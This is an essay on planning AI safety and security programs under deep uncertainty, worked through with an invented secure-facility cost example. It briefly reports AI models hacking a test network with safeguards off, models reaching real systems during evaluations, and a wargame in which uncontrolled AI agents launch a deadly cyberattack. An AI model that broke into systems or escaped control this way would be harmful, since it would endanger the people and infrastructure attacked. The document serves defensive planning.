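# Planning AI safety and security programs when the threat picture changes every few months

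## Fast-changing threats and slow-to-build defenses

AI safety and security programs aim to prevent the serious harm that advanced AI systems could cause if someone steals them, customers misuse them, or they behave in ways their makers did not intend. AI developers, governments and charitable foundations pay for these programs, and they usually commit the money for years at a time, for example by signing a construction contract, setting up an institute or making a three-year grant. But the threats have lately changed every few months, so a defense that takes two years to build may come too late or guard against something that no longer matters much.

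Water managers and coastal engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They must plan dikes and reservoirs without knowing how far the sea will rise or where the rain will fall, and they have developed methods for committing money in stages and changing plans along the way. AI programs could borrow those methods or use short cycles of review and correction instead. Which would work better depends a good deal on how long each defense takes to build and how much notice its builders get.

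### What the money buys and how long it takes

Protecting model weights can be the most expensive item. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without its developer's controls. Protecting them requires hardened data centers, vetted staff and equipment that limits how fast data can leave the building. Misuse filters, a much smaller item, are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block help with, say, a cyberattack. Capability testing measures what a model can do, ideally before release. Monitoring checks a model in live use for signs of abuse or misbehavior. Incident response requires a standing team with rehearsed procedures to contain a breach and get systems running again. Government expertise means having officials who can run their own tests and judge a developer's claims independently.

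These purchases differ enormously in lead time, the time from the decision to act until the measure works.

The best-supported build time is for capability testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest hacking test, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's history also gives a rough guide to how long government expertise takes to build. The institute has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and by 2026 it was building tests that only the newest models could pass. The other figures below are estimates, and a particular organization's actual figures might be half or double these.

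| Investment | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | 1 to 3 months to adapt one, up to 6 for a new one | Estimate |
| Monitoring | 3 to 9 months | Estimate |
| Capability testing | 5 months for one hard test | Constantin |
| Incident response | 6 to 12 months, with hiring and rehearsals | Estimate |
| Protection of model weights | 6 to 18 months to harden an existing site, 2 years or more for a new one | Estimate |
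| Government expertise | 2 to 3 years | Estimate from AISI's history |

The times in this table are measured from the decision. They don't include getting the budget approved beforehand, which can easily add another year in a government.

### How the threat moved in 2026

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and released it only to selected organizations. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit development (working out how to use a known software flaw to make a system do something it should not) rather than discovery (finding the flaw). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about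 three months ahead. A planner who had extended the trend line would have expected Mythos-level skill in November rather than April.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. One security company said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (paid, authorized break-in attempts) in under three weeks. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI could not rule out that the jump was due more to the money than to the model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So the seven-month figure is good evidence about exploits, but not about hacking ability as a whole.

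Progress did not slow after April. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a UK government assessment that AI hacking capability now doubles every four months, down from every eight. Over the two years it takes to build a secure facility, the older rate would multiply capability by 8 and the newer one by 64. What a doubling means in practice depends heavily on how capability is measured, but over a long project the gap between the two rates is huge on any measure.

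In the autumn the security firm Irregular compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 17% for Sol and 39% for Astra on hard challenges against real software and hardware, and 27% and 59% on long attack scenarios. Neither model solved a challenge in the top difficulty class.

AISI's Zero Energy test uses a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test every time, but that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded whenever a run was completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute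 had expected the test to last a lot longer. The result has limits, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Still, a test that took AISI five months to prepare was out of date as a measure of the best models on the day it was first used, which is a problem for anyone who funds testing.

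Attacks on real organizations rose later than the benchmarks did. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as September 22, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The rise came in Japan in October, when the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Leaks over roughly half a year exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice the country's population. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes the same wave in South Korea. Breach reports are a rough measure of attacks because one compromised supplier can produce many of them. Investigators suspect AI was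 involved in many of these cases but have not shown it in each.

The last set of numbers concerns AI progress in general. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models on its own code, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the models' score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

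It is unclear how planners should respond to this. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on December 5 that two broader indices of capability do not show the same break. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues for a rival explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problem and gained the benefits of two years of research at once. If so, the steep stretch is a one-time catch-up and the old pace may return; if not, any plan that assumes the old pace is already out of date. Data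 from one company over less than a year cannot show whether this explanation is right.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for cyber defense, reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin 2026: *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers now run cheap automated frameworks that work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. The frameworks exploit old weaknesses and, according to the agency, give attackers no capability they could not already get. The agency also said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

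Other evidence from the autumn fits this. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Over the summer, models from four large developers reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

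This is partly good news for budgets, because patching, access control and backups were worth buying in 2024 and are worth more now. But defenders have far less time to act. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, and the NCSC wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also warns that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

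That reassurance may not last. Zero Energy followed many defensive best practices, but the models still broke in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The two findings are compatible because the NCSC was describing what attackers did in the field, largely with cheap open models, while AISI was testing the strongest models available with their safeguards off. AISI estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the strongest ones by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable hacking skill during 2027. Until then, "nothing new" is a fair description of the attacks, but it would be risky to plan a facility that opens in 2028 on the assumption that this will still be true.

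### Warning time, reversibility and lock-in

A trigger is a value, fixed in advance, at which a planner starts a specified action. Warning time is the time between reaching the trigger and the harm it warns of. If the warning time is at least as long as the lead time, the planner can wait for the trigger. If it is shorter, the planner is exposed for the difference between the two.

Nobody had an agreed trigger for AI hacking in 2026, but we can work out how much warning some candidates would have given before attacks rose from September. The Mythos announcement in April would have given about five months. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the timeline was months, not years, which left about three months. *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports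 that more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, warned on August 31 of a surge within months, which left weeks at best. Five months is enough to adapt a filter or build one hard test, but a facility with a 24-month lead time, even if started in April, would have left its owner exposed for 19 months.

Waiting to see attacks would have been worse. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on November 3, officials were pointing to a flood of newly found flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that a trigger tied to observed attacks would have fired a month or two after the harm began.

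NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A new secure site takes roughly that long to complete, which leaves no slack for delays.

The reversibility of a measure is how much money and freedom of action planners get back if they abandon it. Engineers can switch off a misuse filter in an afternoon, but a half-built secure data center has little resale value. A minister can disband a team of government experts in a month, but a successor may need years to rebuild it. Inaction can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen.

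Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice makes later alternatives impossible or very costly. It can happen even when an investment keeps its resale value. For example, a developer might design its secure site around one supplier's chips and find three years later that the models it most needs to protect run on another supplier's. The site still works and the developer could sell it at a fair price, but moving would cost so much that it stays there.

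### Two ways to plan

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of planning methods for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are or how to value the outcomes. Its users look for robust plans, which perform acceptably across many plausible futures, rather than the plan that performs best in the most likely one, as conventional planners do. Many also lay out a pathway, which is a sequence of measures with points for switching between them, and choose signposts, which are indicators of whether the plan's conditions still hold. Jackson (2026) reasons similarly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, arguing that the ability to absorb and recover from AI incidents is useful across a wide range of futures, especially the bad ones. DMDU requires a lot of analysis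 up front, and it depends on people having imagined roughly the right futures and chosen signposts that change early enough.

Short-horizon iteration requires much less foresight. A team plans one cycle ahead, acts, observes the result and revises. This suits a year like 2026, when a list of scenarios from January could have been badly wrong by May, and measures such as misuse filters, which a team can change within a single cycle. The NCSC's remark that "different tools come and go" is a decent argument for it. But a team that only looks three months ahead has no natural point at which to start a two-year defense project, because the project would yield nothing in that time. The method also relies on mistakes showing up quickly and being survivable.

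### An invented facility

The following example uses invented figures to compare the two approaches in dollars. A developer is considering a secure facility for its model weights.

- The facility takes 24 months to build, in two stages of 12 months each.
- The first stage, design and site, costs $10 million. The second, construction, costs $50 million.
- Each month in which a capable attacker is active and the facility is unfinished costs $10 million.
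- The attacker never comes, comes at month 12, or comes at month 30. Once active, it stays active.

If the developer starts at once, the facility opens at month 24. An attacker who comes at month 12 then has 12 months to do damage, which costs $120 million, twice the price of the facility. An attacker who comes at month 30 finds the facility finished. If the developer instead waits for the attacker to appear before starting, it is exposed for 24 months and loses $240 million whether the attacker comes at month 12 or month 30, but it spends nothing if the attacker never comes. It can also pay for only the first stage and decide about construction later. The example assigns no probabilities to the three futures because the developer's own experts would not agree on any.

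## Choosing without agreed probabilities

Conventional planning cannot settle the facility example, because without agreed probabilities nobody can work out which option costs least on average. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is this severe. Whether AI threats are this uncertain depends on what people disagree about and how far ahead they look.

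### What makes uncertainty deep

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can calculate from probabilities and losses, from uncertainty, which they cannot. DMDU methods are built for deep uncertainty, which is a more specific idea. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition from the researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes, under which uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or disagree about, at least one of the models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

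Walker and colleagues also devised a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance, with these levels in between.

| Level | What planners know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | Garbage collection |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | Choosing a supermarket line |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
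| 4a | Many plausible futures and competing models | A region's climate late this century |
| 4b | Only that they do not know | An event without precedent |

Deep uncertainty is level 4. Study can resolve a simple lack of knowledge, but not deep uncertainty. A manager can find out in an afternoon how many employees can copy a model's weights, but no study can establish today whether a capable attacker will turn up in 2029.

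The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows what can happen when planners treat level 4 as level 1. Most passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. More precise data on rail travel would hardly have helped, because the forecasters had misunderstood the market.

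### Do AI threats qualify?

The best-known evidence is about timelines. In April and May 2026, a large panel estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median year of 2047.

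A 26-year gap between the quartiles is very wide for budget planning, but it mostly reflects uncertainty within a typical forecast. A wide probability distribution is still only level 2 if everyone accepts it. To show deep uncertainty, we need evidence that people disagree about the distribution or about how AI progress works.

In surveys from Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of the gap could exist because staff know more, or because people who believe in fast progress choose to work at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of disagreement among experts. The gap still matters for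 public programs, because ministers and taxpayers belong to the general public.

Disagreement about how the system works is better evidence. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of a small sample, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, on what would follow if AI research sped up. Some people think automating the research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. People could agree on the date of automation and still disagree about its effects, which is the kind of dispute the definition describes.

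People also value the outcomes differently. A developer may count stolen weights mainly as lost revenue, while its government counts them as a military loss.

The argument against calling all this uncertainty deep is that some trends are regular and short-range forecasting has become good and cheap. Even Mythos Preview, the surprise of the spring, was only about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held 5 of the top 10 places in a Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville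 works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These scores are relative, so they show that bots have caught up with professionals but not how accurate either group is on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel missed badly on AI. It forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Most of the increase that the experts expected over eight months had happened in 18 days.

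The answer therefore depends on the horizon. For the next six months or so, planners can treat AI threats as ordinary uncertainty by using forecasts, assigning probabilities and leaving a generous margin for a sudden jump. Between six months and two years, a few scenarios with different rates of progress reflect the uncertainty better than a single probability distribution. Beyond two years the uncertainty is deep, because the rate of progress is disputed and differences in it compound. For example, the UK government's older and newer estimates of how quickly AI hacking ability doubles imply very different attackers by the time a secure site is finished. The exact boundaries are a matter of judgment, and they will move if forecasters start to predict AI capabilities well a year or two ahead.

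### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a DMDU method with roots in a 1982 argument at RAND. Argentina had landed forces on the Falkland Islands, and the British task force needed two months to get there. RAND staff who distrusted its computer models of combat challenged the modelers to predict the war. The modelers declined, saying the models existed to provide insight. The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions.

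RDM responds to the skeptics by using the model to learn when a plan fails. Analysts run the model many times under different assumptions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

To **frame the decision**, the people who will make it, and ideally those it affects, list what they want, what they can do, what they cannot control and how these connect. In the facility example, the developer wants a low total cost and cannot control when the attacker comes or how much damage follows. It can build at once, wait, or stage the work, which here means completing stage one now and starting construction when the attacker appears. Simple arithmetic connects these options to their costs, whereas a water agency would use a computer model of its rivers and reservoirs.

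**Analysts run each strategy through many futures.** The strategies can come from an existing plan, a public debate or an optimization program. Analysts vary all the important unknowns together and store the results. For the facility, they might let the attacker arrive in any month and the monthly damage range from $1 million to $20 million, instead of fixing it at $10 million. That would give them thousands of runs for each strategy.

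This step, called **scenario discovery**, identifies the conditions under which a strategy fails. Analysts first define what counts as failure, and then an algorithm searches for a short description of the futures in which the strategy fails. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the whole range of futures and trims it gradually until mostly failures remain. The description has to be simple enough to use and still cover most of the failures.

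The facility example is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a strategy fails if it costs more than $100 million in total, including damage. Building at once costs $60 million, which leaves $40 million for damage. If the attacker does $10 million of damage a month, this plan fails if the attacker arrives before month 20. Staging also costs $60 million once the attacker appears, but it always leaves at least 12 months of exposure, so it fails if damage exceeds about $3.3 million a month, no matter when the attacker arrives. A developer that prefers to stage would therefore do better to estimate the monthly cost of exposure than to argue about timelines.

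Analysts compare how each strategy performs in the futures that matter and show what the developer gives up by choosing one over another. To do this, they need a measure of robustness.

**Revise.** The failures usually suggest a better strategy, which the analysts then test against the same futures. People often change the objectives or the list of unknowns as well.

A full analysis of this kind is expensive. Marchau and colleagues consider it most worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the planners have many options, and the system is too complicated for experts to trace the effects of a policy by intuition. If intuition is good enough, a few written scenarios may suffice.

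### Regret and satisficing in the facility example

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future. With costs, the formula for strategy *s* in future *f* is:

regret(*s*, *f*) = cost(*s*, *f*) − lowest cost of any strategy in *f*

The minimax regret rule takes each strategy's largest regret and picks the strategy for which this number is smallest.

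Satisficing means settling for good enough. A simple satisficing measure of robustness is the share of futures in which a strategy stays within a limit:

robustness(*s*) = number of futures where cost(*s*, *f*) ≤ limit ÷ number of futures

RDM studies commonly use some version of this share. They can set the limit on regret instead of cost, which is useful when some futures are so bad that every strategy looks poor.

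The table shows both measures for the original three futures, with damage again set at $10 million a month. Costs are in millions of dollars, with regrets in parentheses.

| Strategy | Attacker never comes | Comes at month 12 | Comes at month 30 | Largest regret | Futures within $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 60 (60) | 180 (0) | 60 (0) | 60 | 2 of 3 |
| Wait for the attacker | 0 (0) | 300 (120) | 300 (240) | 240 | 1 of 3 |
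| Stage one now, construction on arrival | 10 (10) | 180 (0) | 180 (120) | 120 | 1 of 3 |

Building at once does best on both measures. Its largest regret is $60 million, which the developer would have spent for nothing if no attacker came. Waiting is cheapest in that future but by far the most expensive option in the other two.

Suppose the developer's board refuses to risk $60 million on a threat that may never appear. Staging does badly because the developer is exposed for 12 months during construction, so in the revision step it might add $10 million of spending now to harden its existing site within a year and halve the monthly damage. Staging would then cost $20 million if the attacker never came and $130 million if the attacker came at month 12 or month 30. Its largest regret would fall from $120 million to $70 million, close to the $60 million for building at once. This would give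 the board a reasonable alternative that was not among the original options, which is often more useful than a ranking of those options.

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a different approach, info-gap theory. It starts from a best guess and measures how wrong the guess can be before a strategy misses its requirement:

info-gap robustness(*s*) = largest error *h* such that cost(*s*, *f*) ≤ limit for every *f* within *h* of the best guess

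If the developer's limit on total cost is $100 million and its best guess is that the attacker will come at month 30, building at once has a robustness of 10 months. The attacker could come as early as month 20 and the total cost would still be exactly $100 million. Staging has no robustness, because it costs $180 million even if the guess is right.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized the method for searching only around the guess. Under severe uncertainty the guess may be badly wrong, in which case a strategy's performance near it matters little. A developer that guessed month 30 would give building immediately a score of 10 months, but one that guessed month 12 would give it a score of zero. Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a version of a much older rule, Abraham Wald's maximin, which picks the strategy with the best worst case. Ben-Haim responds that planners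 often have a guess but no credible worst case, and that the method does not require a worst case.

Sniedovich's objection to info-gap theory seems decisive when planning for AI threats more than about two years ahead, because the initial guess would determine the result and experts don't agree on one. Over a few months, when a team has a decent estimate and wants to know how wrong it could be before the plan fails, info-gap theory is quick and quite informative.

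### Should planners use probabilities anyway?

Many decision theorists would say that the developer's choice implies probabilities even if the developer never states them. Building at once and staging cost the same if the attacker comes at month 12. Building at once saves $120 million if the attacker comes at month 30, but costs $50 million more if the attacker never comes. It therefore has the lower average cost only if an attacker at month 30 is more than 5/12 as likely as no attacker at all. A developer that builds at once is acting as though it believed this, so it may as well state the belief and let other people check it.

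Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of confidence, which people can have even about a unique event. Climate planners have also disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to future emissions. Some argue that scientists cannot derive reliable ones. Others reply that if scientists give none, people who know less will supply their own.

The 5/12 calculation also shows the appeal of RDM. The experts no longer need to agree on three probabilities, because the choice between these two options depends on a single ratio. An expert who puts it at 0.6 and another who puts it at 3 disagree widely about the threat, but both should vote to build. Marchau and colleagues call this agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions. RDM also allows probabilities, and analysts sometimes test a strategy against a set of rival distributions.

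Working in this order has a political advantage. When a plan rests on a forecast, its opponents can attack the forecast without discussing the plan. A plan that performs acceptably under both sides' forecasts is harder to block that way.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, offers a more philosophical reply. Bayesian theory starts from a finished table of options, possible states of the world and consequences. Helgeson argues that DMDU methods contribute most before that, in making the table, and that this is why theorists who look for a new decision rule in them are puzzled.

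One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The planners wanted the reservoirs to have at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The analysts worked backward from that goal to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing system would miss it. This reduced the range of possible climates to two states, too dry and wet enough, so the climate scientists only had to judge how likely each was. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both slight and disastrous shortfalls.

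The Bayesian objection is therefore strong against anyone who rejects probabilities on principle, but it does not refute most of RDM. A single owner with settled beliefs can reasonably assign probabilities and average over the outcomes. When a board, a foundation and a regulator must all approve the same project but hold different beliefs, they will make more progress by finding out which of their disagreements affect the choice.

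### When the futures or the measure decide the ranking

A harder problem for RDM is that an analyst can change the winner without changing any fact about the world. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge that robustness measures sometimes rank strategies differently and that none is best in all circumstances. The facility example has this problem on a small scale:

- Wald's rule compares worst cases and gives a tie between building at once and staging, at $180 million each.
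- Laplace's rule treats all futures as equally likely. Building wins with an average of $100 million, against $123 million for staging and $200 million for waiting.
- Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, staging wins at $95 million, against $120 million for building and $150 million for waiting.
- The satisficing measure favors building with a limit of $100 million. With a limit of $50 million, building fails in every future and the other two strategies succeed in one.

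The list of futures matters just as much. If the analysts leave out the attacker who comes at month 30, the largest regret of staging falls from 120 to 10, while that of building at once stays at 60, and staging becomes the clear choice. Measured by regret, the case for building at once therefore depends entirely on the analysts thinking to include that attacker. McPhail, Maier and colleagues trace disagreements between measures to three choices in *Robustness Metrics* (2018): whether to score performance or regret, which futures to count, and how to combine the scores.

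The usual reply is that planners should choose the measure when they frame the decision, since it expresses what they care about. A small company that a $180 million loss would bankrupt has good reason to look at worst cases, while a large funder with many projects can reasonably look at averages. This is reasonable, but only if the planners choose before they see the results. Otherwise an analyst can try several measures and report the one that favors the boss's project. A sensible program would write down its limit, its measure and its list of futures at the start, and publish the ranking under at least one other measure.

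No measure can correct for a future that planners left out. In all three of the example's futures, the finished facility works. If attackers could get past it by bribing an employee, building at once would cost $60 million without reducing the damage, and none of the calculations above would show this.

### Stress tests on AI so far

RAND is one of several groups that have run exercises set in imagined AI futures. Its series is called Day After AGI, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Girven, who writes for RAND's center on AGI, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

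*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario. The participants play senior US officials advising the President 12 to 18 months in the future. A huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

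The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military move around Taiwan, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw that they could not do both, and asked for the ability to trace an attack quickly. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

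The participants called such steps "no-regret" options, but they used the term more loosely than it is used in RDM. The exercise did not compare each step's cost with its benefit across different futures. The scenario also begins with the attack already under way, so it cannot show whether the spending would be worthwhile if no attack came. In the facility example, every strategy that spends money before the attacker appears has some regret in the quiet future.

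The mix of people also varied a lot between runs. About 50 took part, and 11 of the 17 current or former government officials were in the same run. The RAND team changed small details of the scenario between runs and says it would need many more runs to judge which policies are best. The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people find they lack in a crisis, which can help a funder decide what to look into but not how much to spend.

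A Canadian exercise covered a wider range of futures in less detail. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran with Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five versions of 2030:

- AI progress stalls.
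- AI becomes very capable, though short of AGI, and society becomes fragile.
- Rival powers each control a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
- A single power controls the only one.
- Nobody controls it.

The organizers built these five scenarios from three unknowns: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier. Five speeds of progress, two degrees of control and three numbers of developers would give 30 combinations. The organizers picked the five because they could bring out neglected risks, so they are not a fair sample of what may happen, and counting how many of them a policy survives would mean little.

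The workshop also mostly chose responses for each future separately, whereas RDM tests one strategy against all of them. The suggested response to the stall is to promote AI adoption and strengthen cyber defenses. But the main danger in the second future is that people gradually hand over too many decisions to AI, and promoting adoption could make that worse. Stronger cyber defenses look useful in both. A program could do this cross-check in an afternoon by scoring each budget item against each of the five futures, if only as good, acceptable or bad.

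Going further would take a computer model. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI governance researchers simulate how technology and institutions interact and search for policies that hold up across many assumptions. It would be hard to model how spending affects harm. A water agency has decades of records on rainfall and demand, but nobody has comparable records on how much hardening a data center lowers the chance that a government's hackers steal an AI model. The first simulations would therefore mostly show what follows from the assumptions built into them, though a funder could still use them to decide which assumptions to spend money on checking.

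## Adaptive plans and pathways

Stress tests show where a plan would fail, but planners still have to decide which failures to guard against now and which to leave until later. Researchers developed Assumption-Based Planning, Dynamic Adaptive Planning and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways to help with this, and each method borrowed from the one before it.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

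RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been predicting a most likely future by extending current trends. That works poorly over 30 years, and after the Soviet Union collapsed it also worked poorly over much shorter periods. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) therefore starts with the assumptions in an organization's existing plan, which the organization can know today.

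Planners first list the assumptions whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly. They then look for plausible events that could make each one fail within the planning period. For every vulnerable assumption, they choose a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be welcome. A hedging action prepares the organization in case the assumption fails anyway. To find a hedging action, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

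In the facility example, one such assumption is that no attacker can get in by bribing an employee. The signpost might be reports of strangers approaching staff at AI companies. Better vetting would be a shaping action, and a rule that nobody can reach the weights alone would be a hedging action.

The method improves an existing plan rather than producing a new one. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. It did well on that measure in the Army, but this is fairly weak evidence, because planners can find a method useful even if it does not improve their results.

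### Preparing responses in advance

Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which Warren Walker and colleagues outlined in 2001, makes adaptation part of the plan from the start. Planners set objectives, draft an initial plan and list the conditions it needs to succeed. They take some immediate actions to protect it, then choose signposts, triggers and a prepared response to each trigger. They plan for good surprises as well as bad ones.

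Marchau and colleagues sort the immediate actions by how likely the event is and whether it would help or hurt. These are the main kinds, each with an example from AI security:

- Mitigating actions reduce the harm from something that is almost certain to happen. Attackers will keep looking for exposed passwords, so a developer can require a physical security key for all access to its weights.
- Hedging actions reduce the harm from something that may never happen. A developer that cannot tell whether a foreign government will go after its weights can pay for the design of a hardened site.
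- Seizing actions take advantage of an opportunity that is almost certain. AI tools can now find many software flaws cheaply, so a developer can run them on its own code before attackers do.
- Shaping actions change conditions outside the organization. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers secure their whole development environment and share the details with a government agency on request. If this became law, careful developers would lose less ground to careless ones.

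The book adds exploiting actions, which resemble seizing actions but apply to opportunities that may not arise.

The prepared responses can get stronger as the change they respond to gets larger. Marchau and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport that uses made-up thresholds. If KLM, the airport's main airline, moved 25% of its flights elsewhere, the airport would look for other carriers. At 50% it would rebuild the terminal for passengers who start or end their journeys in Amsterdam, and at 80% it would reconsider the whole plan. The airport would also design a new runway immediately but start building it only if crosswinds became frequent enough or demand doubled.

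Grades like these would help an AI funder distinguish evidence that calls for a small correction from evidence that the whole plan is wrong. But the preparations cost money and may turn out to be unnecessary, and monitoring can be expensive over a long period. Politicians may also resist committing in advance.

### Conditions instead of dates

Planners using a plan of this kind can still overlook that today's measure rules out a better one later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that maps sequences of measures. It relies on the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which a measure no longer meets its objective and another is needed.

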